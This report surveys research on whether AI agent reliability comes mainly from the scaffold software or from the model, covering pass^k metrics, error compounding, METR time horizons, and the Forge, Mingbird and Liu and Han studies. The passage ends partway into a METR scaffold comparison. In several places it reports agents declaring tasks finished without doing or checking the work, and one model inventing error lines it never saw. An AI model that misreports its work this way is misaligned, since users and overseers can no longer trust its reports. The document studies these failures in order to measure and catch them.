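# How Much of AI Agent Reliability Comes from Scaffolding and How Much from the Model

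## Models, scaffolds and how agent reliability is measured

An AI agent is a language model running inside a scaffold, the software that sends the model its instructions, executes the actions it proposes and decides when the work is over. Many sources call this software a harness. A benchmark score for an agent always measures the model and scaffold together. Companies use agents to repair code, answer customers and search the web. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a pair of model and scaffold, and divides the scaffold's work into six parts: what the model observes, what stays in its context, how the loop runs, which actions are available, where files and other state live, and how the system verifies results.

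Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. In May 2026, Zambelli announced in the forum post *Show HN* that a scaffold called Forge had raised a small model's success rate on multi-step tasks from about 53% to about 99%. Liu and Han (2026), however, found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that swapping one production scaffold for another changed about as many task outcomes as running the same one again. Whether these findings conflict depends on what each study held fixed and how it counted success.

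### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex gets around this, using the example of a user who wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README, the file that introduces the software to newcomers.

The scaffold first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for the scaffold to do something. Here it produces a tool call to print the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the call and the file's text to the prompt, and sends the whole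 prompt back to the model. The model can then produce another call that edits the file, which the scaffold also executes. The loop stops when the model produces a message without a tool call, such as a note that the diagram is in place.

The prompt grows with every pass, and a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long. An agent's closing message is weak evidence that the work is done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

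Most scaffolds add to this basic loop. An external check tests the model's output using something other than the model's judgement, such as a unit test or a database lookup. A retry gives the model another attempt after a check or a tool reports failure. A constrained tool makes some wrong actions impossible, or rejects them before they run. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), software inspects each proposed tool call before it runs. If the call lacks a user ID, the model receives a message naming the missing parameter and can try again. After a set number of attempts, the scaffold blocks the call and alerts a person.

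Checks built into an agent's tools usually cover only part of what can go wrong. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a customer-service desk whose tools reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. But they accept whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, even though the airline's written policy determines that number.

### Capability and reliability

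An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next because a model's output varies. Researchers measure capability with pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds on at least one of k attempts at a task, and reliability with pass^k, the chance that it succeeds on all k. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent must consistently get the same request right.

If an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time, the probability that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99.2%. The probability that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Pass@4 is the relevant measure when a test suite can pick out a working program from four candidates, while pass^4 is relevant when each attempt is a different customer's refund.

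In practice, an evaluator has to estimate an agent's true success rate from a limited number of runs. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k observed runs that contain only successes. If seven of ten runs succeed, 35 of the 210 possible sets of four contain only successes, which gives 17%. Raising the observed 70% to the fourth power gives 24%, and on average this shortcut overstates pass^4 because the observed rate is itself uncertain.

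Raising a benchmark's average score to a power is an even more misleading way to estimate how often an agent will succeed on every one of several attempts. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the agent would have solved 2% of them in all of eight attempts. It solved about 25%, which is still poor but more than ten times what the average implied, because it nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. The evaluation organisation METR reports the same pattern for a later model, GPT-5, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest.

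Independence between runs therefore has to mean independence given the task. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data are all passes or all failures, while independence would predict about 60%. Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce this agreement, and so can a shared fault, such as one affecting several runs launched together on the same infrastructure. Zhao found no clear extra agreement among runs launched together, though the test would often have missed a modest amount.

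In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from three companies five times on each task of two benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. Their consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)². The score is 0.16 for the 70% task above and 1 for a task the agent either always or never solves, so a high score does not necessarily mean the agent is useful. They used a single scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that another might have produced different results. The study therefore shows that agents are inconsistent, but not how much of that inconsistency a better scaffold would remove.

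### How errors compound

The same arithmetic applies within one long attempt. If a task has t steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failed step ruins the task, the agent completes it with probability p^t. In *Forge*, Zambelli (2026) gives the usual example of a 95% success rate per step, which yields a 77% chance of completing five steps. Over a hundred steps, the chance falls to 0.6%.

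*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). An agent with 95% accuracy per step can go about 13 steps before its chance of success drops below half. At 99%, it can go almost 69. More encouragingly, then, a four-point gain in accuracy per step, from any source, lets the agent handle tasks about five times as long, though a benchmark of short tasks would barely show the improvement.

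All this assumes that errors are independent, so each step fails at the same rate whatever happened before it, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the rate stays constant by giving models a dictionary of words and numbers and asking for a running total, one word per turn. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, yet accuracy per turn fell as it went on. The researchers then edited the conversation history to include varying shares of wrong answers. The higher the share, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

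Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found something similar in tool-using agents. A geometric decline like p^t fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but within long runs the accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Most of the models were small or old by 2026 standards and the tasks were synthetic, so the accuracy levels should not be carried over to current systems. The formula p^t is best used as a reference point, because it is too optimistic when one error makes others more likely and too pessimistic when the agent detects and repairs failed steps, which checks and retries are meant to help it do.

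### Three comparisons

Write S(m, h) for the success rate of model m in scaffold h on a fixed set of tasks. Studies of scaffolding report one of these differences, and sometimes more than one:

- a bare baseline against a scaffold, S(m, h) − S(m, h₀), where h₀ is the least scaffolding in the study;
- one working scaffold against another, S(m, h₁) − S(m, h₂);
- one model against another, S(m₁, h) − S(m₂, h).

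They answer different questions, and an invented example shows how far apart the answers can lie.

| | Bare baseline | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 92% | 90% |
| Large model | 85% | 96% | 97% |

Adding scaffold A to the bare small model raises its score by 42 percentage points. Switching from scaffold A to scaffold B changes either model's score by at most two points. Replacing the small model with the large one adds 35 points without a scaffold but only four with scaffold A. Different authors could therefore truthfully report that scaffolding nearly doubles performance, that the choice of scaffold hardly matters, or that the model matters a great deal. The table also shows an interaction, meaning that part of the score depends on the specific pairing of model and scaffold. The small model scores higher with scaffold A, while the large model scores higher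 with scaffold B.

The measured effect of a scaffold depends on what the bare baseline contains. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% when only a minimal piece of software linked it to the benchmark, and 73.4% once that link was complete. The 54-point difference reflects how well the scaffold was connected to the test. A baseline that lacks a necessary part will make any complete scaffold look powerful. Comparing two finished products, by contrast, cannot show how much the loop, the tools and the error messages contribute, because both products already contain them. The measured effect of the model likewise depends on how much the chosen models differ.

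Any of these differences could be due to chance if it is small enough. Liu and Han cite work in which an unchanged agent's scores varied by 2.2 to 6 points across ten reruns of a standard coding benchmark. A three-point gain based on one run of each version may therefore be noise.

### The benchmarks and METR's time horizon

Five benchmarks supply much of the evidence on scaffolds and models:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems from popular Python projects, and a solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others.
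- Terminal-Bench sets technical jobs on a command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model.
- GAIA asks questions that a general assistant must answer by browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps.
- AppWorld sets everyday errands across simulated apps, such as email and payments, which the agent completes by writing code that operates the apps.
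- τ-bench has an agent serve a simulated retail or airline customer under a written policy, and grades the final state of the database as well as what the agent told the customer.

Benchmarks contain mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

METR's time horizon measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% time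 horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter.

Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation close to the compounding formula. If an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, its 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

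Ord changed position in 2026 and concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao showed that a horizon curve cannot establish this, because a mix of easier and harder tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative. In METR's data, they gave no evidence that the risk declines. For five leading models in the older data release, they suggested that it does not decline, but under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Using a 50% horizon to estimate the task length an agent could handle 99% of the time is therefore guesswork. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

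The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not support measurements above 16 hours. It published new results in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

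A time horizon also depends on both the model and the scaffold. Before the main test, METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable scaffold and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. In the notation above, METR reports S(m, h) with h chosen to suit m, so the gap between two models' horizons can be partly due to differences between their scaffolds.

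## The case that scaffolding supplies most of the reliability

Researchers who credit the scaffold with most of an agent's reliability start from how small models fail. A small model often has the knowledge a task requires but fails because of a procedural error, such as a badly formatted tool call or a closing message about a file it never wrote. Ordinary software can detect such errors, and often repair them, whatever the subject of the task. Zambelli therefore attributes the reliability gap between small local models and the best commercial models mainly to the framework. On this view, the commercial models keep an advantage only in tasks that require hard reasoning.

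Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, argue much the same for models with one to nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights). They argue that a language model may have learned what a literature review looks like without having learned to check whether a file exists. In their account, small models need a scaffold to supply this procedural control, which large models provide themselves. This leaves open how much a scaffold adds to a large model.

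The mechanical faults that recur in this work are these:

- The model writes a tool call in the wrong format, gives it malformed arguments or names a tool that does not exist.
- It replies in plain text when the task needs a tool call, or never calls a tool at all.
- It skips a required step or takes steps in the wrong order.
- It repeats one action until its budget runs out.
- It types commands for the wrong operating system.
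- It stops early with files missing, or reports success without checking.
- Its history fills the context window and crowds out the task.

Errors compound over a long task, so removing even infrequent faults can sharply raise the success rate without changing the model's reasoning.

### How Forge handles a model's output

Forge is an open-source Python library that adds checks and corrections to a single agent loop and works with any set of tools. According to Zambelli, it first checks the tool calls in each response against the list of available tools, which catches unknown names and malformed calls before anything runs. Some models produce a sensible call in the wrong notation, such as a code block inside an ordinary message. Forge's rescue parsing extracts the call and rewrites it in the standard format. Zambelli considers this the biggest practical gain for Mistral's models.

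If validation still fails, Forge sends the model up to three retry nudges by default, each a short message that explains the fault and asks for another attempt. Models of around eight billion parameters (8B) choose unreliably between writing text and calling a tool. Forge can remove that choice by adding an artificial tool called "respond", which the model calls to message the user, so that every valid output is a tool call.

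With optional step enforcement, a developer can list required steps, steps that must come before others, and the tool that ends the task. Forge then blocks any call that breaks the order, so part of the solution comes from the developer. Error recovery returns a faulty call to the model as a tool error, and the model can try again up to a limit on consecutive errors. Context compaction shortens the older history when the conversation approaches its budget, which Forge can set based on the graphics card's memory.

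Small choices in the scaffolding affect reliability. Forge's *Releases* (2026) reports that when corrections arrived as user messages, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b consistently kept making calls out of order until it reached the limit on such violations. Forge now returns corrections as the result of the failed call, which is how models trained on tool use have usually seen errors.

### From 53% to 99%

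Zambelli tested Forge on nine multi-step scenarios, running each 50 times for more than 50 combinations of model and serving software. An 8B model completed about 53% of its runs without Forge and about 99% with it. Zambelli reports that the guarded 8B model came within a point of the leading commercial models using the same guardrails. It also beat those commercial models when they ran without guardrails and completed between 49% and 87% of their runs.

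Serving software loads a model's weights and passes messages in and out. Identical weights scored 0% with one server and 78% with another, which supports the view that weights alone do not determine reliability. The gap also means that a faulty connection between model and server can look like a very large scaffold effect, as with the incomplete benchmark link that Liu and Han cite.

Forge (2026) includes an ablation, which switches components off to measure their contributions. One setting leaves everything on, one turns everything off, and the other five remove, respectively, rescue parsing, both rescue parsing and retry nudges, step enforcement, error recovery, and compaction. With everything off, every model, including the most capable, scored 0% on error recovery. Zambelli calls this "an architectural gap, not a capability gap".

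The gap is architectural, but it is in the baseline. Such different models probably all score exactly zero because the bare loop gives them no way to continue after an error. Ordinary agents do have a way to continue. The Codex loop described earlier, for example, puts a command's output back into the prompt, so the model can read an error message and try something else. Failing this scenario also limits a model's overall score. If all nine scenarios count equally, a model that always fails one can reach at most 89%, and the best unguarded commercial model reached 87%. Forge therefore had almost nothing to fix in that model apart from error recovery. The same scenario accounts for at least ten of the small model's 46 points.

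The comparison with commercial models has another weakness. Forge notes that all its results for Anthropic's Claude models before June 2026 came from runs without extended thinking, the mode in which they reason at length before acting. The project now considers this the wrong baseline for a suite that tests reasoning. With scores at 99%, the nine scenarios were also too easy to show any difference between a guarded small model and a guarded large one.

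Zambelli also wrote both Forge and the test. The test scenarios suit Forge because they are built around malformed calls and skipped steps, the faults it repairs. The results show that Forge removes these faults when they occur, but not how large a share of failures they make up in ordinary work.

### From single digits to 84%

For version 0.6.0 of Forge, Zambelli later reported that the best 8B configuration scored 86.5% on a new suite of 26 scenarios and 76% on the hardest group. For version 0.7.0, released in May 2026, Zambelli wrote that Forge raises an 8B model's score on that suite from single digits to 84%. The score with Forge is 15 points lower than in the original headline, and the score without it is at least 43 points lower.

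Harder tests explain the first difference. The suite has 13 scenarios in two versions each, for a total of 26 tests. Eighteen form the original tier, and the other eight are a new tier for advanced reasoning. But harder tests cannot fully explain the fall in the baseline. If the bare model still succeeded in 53% of its runs on the nine original scenarios and failed every run of the other 17 tests, it would score 18%.

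Forge's documentation lists several changes in version 0.7.0 but doesn't link any of them to the lower baseline. The project dropped several older models that had scored under 30% without guardrails, added three newer ones, and changed how corrections reach the model. But the overall score moved by only 0.7 points on the 21 configurations present in both versions, so the new code is an unlikely cause. The two headline figures most plausibly come from different configurations. A change of server had already shifted the score of identical weights by 78 points, more than enough to turn a baseline of 53% into one below 10%. The size of Forge's effect therefore depends heavily on which unguarded configuration is the baseline.

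The larger suite also shows which problems remain with the guardrails on. The table below compares how one 8B model, Ministral 3 Instruct, performs when it receives tools through the server's own tool-calling interface and when the tools are described in the prompt. The figures come from results that Forge published in June 2026, all with guardrails on, and are averaged over the two versions of each scenario.

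| Scenarios | 8B model, server interface | 8B model, tools in prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine original scenarios | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Extended recovery from missing data | 49% | 97% | 100% |
| Argument transformation | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| Grounded synthesis | 4% | 99% | 100% |
| Recovery from an inconsistent API | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All 26 | 81% | 84% | 100% |

The first column fits Zambelli's account very well. With guardrails, the small model gets a perfect score on the original scenarios but fails almost completely on two that require more reasoning. In the second column, with the same weights and guardrails, its score on grounded synthesis rises from 4% to 99%, so the low score came from the interface and not from a limit of the model. Its score on argument transformation stays near zero in both columns, which looks more like a real limit. But when the tools for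 another 8B model, IBM's Granite 4.1, were moved into the prompt, its score on that scenario rose from 0% to 100%, while its score on conditional routing fell to zero. A score of zero is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, even with a full set of guardrails.

The table also weakens the claim that larger models do not always outperform smaller ones. In the June results, the 8B Ministral model scored 81.0% and the 14B version scored 77.8%, but the project had compressed the larger model's weights more heavily. With equal compression, the 8B model scored 78.3% and the 14B model 77.8%.

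### Mingbird against three other scaffolds

Forge's headline figures compare a scaffold with its own stripped-down loop. Wang and Huang instead compared their scaffold, Mingbird, with three open-source agents that other people had built: goose, opencode and agent-mini. All four ran the same 18 tasks with the same four models, for 288 runs in total. The tasks included cleaning a dataset, finding and fixing a bug, and writing a user manual from source code. Agents had 90 minutes for most tasks and three hours for the longest. A program scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit, by examining only the files in the working folder, so an agent gained nothing by saying it had finished.

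| Model | Mingbird | goose | opencode | agent-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.821 | 0.271 | 0.017 | 0.247 |
| 4B | 0.876 | 0.801 | 0.465 | 0.706 |
| 12B | 0.906 | 0.772 | 0.539 | 0.576 |
| 35B | 0.941 | 0.679 | 0.896 | 0.092 |
| All four | 0.886 | 0.631 | 0.479 | 0.405 |

The other agents' failures are more informative than the averages. Wang and Huang coded the failures and found that agents most often failed by abandoning a task or never attempting it, rather than by giving a wrong answer. One scaffold made no tool call in 21 of its 72 runs. With the 2B model, the three other scaffolds scored zero in 31 of 54 runs, and 53 of the 54 runs ended within two minutes. A model that attempted a task but lacked the ability to complete it would have used more of its time. These are failures of procedure, which is what we would expect if scaffolding supplies most of the reliability.

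A second 2B model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, showed the same gap, scoring 0.779 in Mingbird and no more than 0.239 in any other scaffold. Mingbird also ranked first or tied for first among the scaffolds tested in all three domains of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The τ²-bench result partly answers the objection that Wang and Huang wrote the 18 tasks themselves.

The comparison still favours Mingbird in several ways. Its developers built it for small models on Windows, which is what the test used, while the other three were designed for large cloud models and Unix-style command lines. On two of the 18 tasks, Mingbird's completion check ran the same test file as the scorer. Wang and Huang also regard agent-mini's score of 0.092 with the 35B model as an integration failure, because most of those runs scored zero and the typical run lasted 27 seconds.

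Most of Mingbird's advantage comes from the smallest model, 2B, where it leads the best alternative by 0.55. At the larger sizes, it leads the best alternative by 0.05 to 0.13, and its lead over goose is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Wang and Huang point out that switching from goose to Mingbird at 2B adds 4.6 times as much as moving from the 2B to the 35B model within Mingbird. But in the same table, moving from the 2B to the 4B model within goose adds 0.53, almost exactly what Mingbird adds at 2B. The 2B model failed in goose, and either a better scaffold or a slightly larger model was enough to fix that.

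### The value of checking that the work is done

Wang and Huang also ran a controlled test of the part of Mingbird that controls when a task counts as finished. When the model declares a task finished, Mingbird checks whether the model has done any work, runs the task's tests if there are any, compares the model's summary with the actual files, and looks for unfinished items in the plan. It also shows the model the open items on its to-do list and the task text again. If a check fails, the run continues.

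The researchers switched these parts off in two stages, using the 2B model on 18 new tasks that were not used in Mingbird's design. Each task ran three times per setting, for 162 runs in total. The average score was 0.861 with everything on, 0.755 without the four checks, and 0.710 without the checks or the to-do reminder. All three settings still repeated the task text to the model. Together, the checks and the reminder raised the average score by 0.152, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.064 to 0.246.

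This is the best single estimate in favour of the scaffold view, because the model, prompt, tools and memory stayed the same. It is much smaller than the 0.55 lead at 2B. Wang and Huang calculate that completion controls could account for 12% to 45% of that lead, though the two figures come from different tasks and different versions of Mingbird. The rest has no comparable explanation, but it could come from other parts of Mingbird or from the difficulty of running the other agents with a very small model on Windows.

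Wang and Huang tested whether an instruction in the prompt could replace a check enforced by software. In every scaffold, they told the model to reread the task, verify each required file and continue if anything was missing. The instruction did not change the ranking or close any scaffold's gap to Mingbird. Enforcement may help by catching runs that would otherwise end too early. Logs from the main comparison show that Mingbird rejected at least one claim of completion in 40 of its 72 runs. Without the check, all 40 would have stopped with something still wrong, but 20 of them went on to produce every required file.

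*EviACT* (2026) reports a cleaner test of the same distinction with a much more capable model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The scaffold repairs software and checks, among other things, whether a patch applies, builds and passes the tests. In one version, the model received the results as advice and could proceed even if a check failed. In the other, the scaffold blocked the next stage until the check passed. On the 300 repair tasks in SWE-bench Lite, the success rate was 72.7% with advice and 81.0% with enforcement (95% interval for the gain: 5.7 to 11.1 points). Both versions ran the same checks and gave the model the same information, so the gain came from no longer letting the model decide whether to proceed. This extends the scaffold view beyond small models, though the gain was eight points rather than 46.

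Checks can also catch faults that begin outside the model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with online services that return bad results without an error message. Its checks improved all seven open models on one benchmark and five of the seven on another. Fine-tuning two small models on the warnings made them follow the checks, but they still needed the checks.

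Most of Mingbird's other mechanisms have less to show for themselves. Wang and Huang built ten small tasks, each of which gave one mechanism a reason to act, and none of the six mechanisms they tested produced a detectable gain in score:

- Telling the model that it was running on Windows cut invalid commands from 1.00 to 0.33 per run, but the model usually recovered from such errors anyway.
- The detector for repeated actions interrupted loops without changing the result.
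- A feature that shortened long command output lowered the score on one task from 1.00 to 0.35. It had cut off the three error lines the model needed, and the model made up three plausible ones.
- The other three mechanisms never came into play.

With only three to six runs per setting, these tests could have missed a moderate benefit. But a scaffold can clearly have many features that haven't been shown to help. Scaffolds also have faults. During the tests, one of Mingbird's safety filters blocked every Python script that contained the word "format" because it treated the word as a command to erase a disk.

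### Format failures and missing knowledge

If small models fail mainly because of procedure, at least one should get the content right but lose marks for form. Cho (2026) found such a case in *It's Not the Size*. Cho gave three models of two to three billion parameters the same 24 tasks under three conditions: the task description alone, the description between two simple labels, and a pipeline in which the model plans, carries out the task, checks its answer and tries again if the check fails. Cho scored every answer by hand as a failure, a partial success or a full success. Three of the tasks needed a web search, which only the pipeline offered, so the fair comparison uses the other 21.

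| Full successes out of 21 | Task alone | With labels | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 16 | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 9 | 17 | 16 |

Given the task alone, LLaMA fully succeeded on only nine tasks but earned at least partial credit on 20. Its content was usually suitable. Seven answers lost marks because they broke the required format, for example by abandoning the requested data structure. Cho calls this scaffold collapse. Counting only full successes would have made the model look far less knowledgeable than it was.

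Adding just two labels around the task raised LLaMA from nine full successes to 17, and the full pipeline did no better. Cho ran the task-alone condition in a separate session with different demands on the graphics card, so the exact gain is uncertain. For the other two models the labels slightly reduced the score, and Qwen lost two successes with the pipeline because its repeated revisions left citations incomplete. Each task ran only once and one person did all the scoring, so differences of one or two tasks are meaningless, but LLaMA's improvement is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

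Gemma improved for a different reason. It completed four more tasks with the pipeline. On three of them, it had run out of time under the other conditions, and the pipeline gave it another attempt. On the fourth, its answer had contained a forbidden word, which the check caught. The model was already able to finish these tasks, given extra time and a simple rule.

Cho also classifies timeouts, forbidden words and broken formats as failures a scaffold can repair, and invented facts as failures it can't, because the model lacks the knowledge. Length errors fall in between. Gemma wrote 542 characters for a report limited to 500, and its own check passed the answer because the model miscounted, though a single line of ordinary code would have caught the error.

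That example points to the main weakness of Cho's pipeline, which is that the model checks its own work. The pipeline accepted all five of Qwen's imperfect answers. It sent all seven of LLaMA's back for another attempt, but none became a full success. Removing a mechanical fault therefore takes both a check that can detect it and a model that can fix it when asked again.

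## The case that the model supplies most of the reliability

Forge and Mingbird helped most where a small model could barely operate its tools. Researchers who give the model most of the credit accept that a broken scaffold makes an agent less reliable. They argue that once a scaffold works at all, further engineering adds little, while a better model adds a lot. In the notation used earlier, they expect S(m, h₁) − S(m, h₂) to be close to zero for two working scaffolds, and S(m₁, h) − S(m₂, h) to be large. Testing this requires knowing how much scores vary by chance, which most scaffold comparisons leave out.

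### Swapping a scaffold and rerunning it

Liu and Han ran seven models in three production scaffolds (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent). They then supplied the missing control by rerunning every model with nothing changed, five of them in all three scaffolds.

The three products differ a great deal. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a shell, and never compresses the history, so a run ends if the conversation outgrows the context window. Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for reading and editing files, and they shorten the history automatically. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of instructions and tool definitions with every step, while OpenCode sends 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent sends 800.

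The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han separated the 45 hardest, which annotators had rated at more than an hour of work, from 447 others. They also cut off web access, because in early runs 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had fetched the published fix. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each pairing solved, with rerun results after the comma.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
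|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 | 17, 18 | 19, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

Scores roughly triple from the model in the top row to the one in the bottom row, but change much less between scaffolds. Each scaffold leads on two models, and two scaffolds tie on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, no two scaffolds differ by more than 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for every difference includes zero.

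Equal averages could hide a scaffold that wins some tasks and loses others. Liu and Han therefore measured the share of tasks that flipped, passing in one run and failing in another. On the hard tasks, the median share was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a scaffold swap, and 26% for a model swap. No scaffold reliably won particular tasks, either. In 12 cases, two scaffolds got different results on a task in both rounds of runs. The same scaffold won both times in five of those cases, and the winner changed in the other seven. The agents also edited mostly the same files. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, the overlap was 0.80 between two runs of one scaffold, 0.79 between two scaffolds with the same model, and 0.74 between two models in the same scaffold.

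### What 45 and 445 tasks can detect

A finding of no difference between two scaffolds is weak evidence that they are equally good if the test could not have detected a difference. When two scaffolds attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which their results differ show which is better, and two runs on the hard set differ on about six of the 45. If the scaffolds were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of winning each of those tasks. The chance that all six favour the same scaffold would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3%, which is just below the usual 5% threshold for significance. With five such tasks the chance is 6%, so the result would not be significant even if one scaffold won all five.

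Liu and Han calculated that at this rate of disagreement, a comparison on 45 tasks has at most a 62% chance of detecting a difference, however large, and about a 50% chance of detecting a 13-point difference. On the larger set of 447 tasks, 445 of which the benchmark's tests could score, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points. Many published claims about scaffolds are based on smaller gains or fewer tasks.

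The useful bounds therefore come from the larger set, on which four models ran. Comparing three pairs of scaffolds on each model gives 12 differences. For eight of them, the 90% interval lies entirely within five points of zero. The other four all involve OpenCode with one of the two Qwen models. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Liu and Han had planned a margin of ten points and tightened it to five after these runs. The tighter margin made their claim harder to support, but they did not choose it in advance.

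A single run can easily mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han also varied Claude Code itself. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the hard tasks in the current release and 34 in a release from a year earlier. It solved 36 and 37 without the file-editing tools. A set of 45 tasks would reveal only a large loss, but a year of product development evidently did not help this model much on these tasks.

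### Two exceptions

With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode solved 70% of tasks, while the other two scaffolds solved 78% and 79%. The likely cause is OpenCode's output cap, which limited each response to 32,000 tokens. If the model was still reasoning when it reached the cap, OpenCode cut it off and did not prompt it to continue. Thirty-four runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed, usually with no changes to the code. An output cap also interrupted 52 runs in Claude Code, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended at the cap.

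Liu and Han tested this explanation in two ways. Quadrupling the cap on 73 affected tasks raised the number of successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Giving OpenCode the continuation prompt that Claude Code uses raised the average success rate on 41 tasks from 58.5% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. Truncation probably explains much of the deficit, but these tests do not prove it. If it does, much of the deficit comes from the kind of procedural fault that supporters of the scaffold view emphasise, and the fault occurred in a widely used product running a fairly capable model.

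In the other exception, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. This figure is probably too high, because it is the largest of 21 differences measured on only 45 tasks, and the two scaffolds were less than two points apart on the larger set. Still, OpenCode did worst with one model and best with another, so a scaffold's ranking with one model is a poor guide to its ranking with others.

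Cost varied more than success rate across scaffolds. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in the number solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found the same pattern with two other models in three open-source scaffolds. On 50 terminal tasks, each model's success rate differed by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

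### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR measured most of its time horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds, and critics have argued that commercial coding products would do better. In February 2026, METR tested this on its own tasks. The simpler scaffold, ReAct, has the model take an action, receive the result and repeat. The other, Triframe, has one copy of the model generate advice before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex, both running GPT-5.

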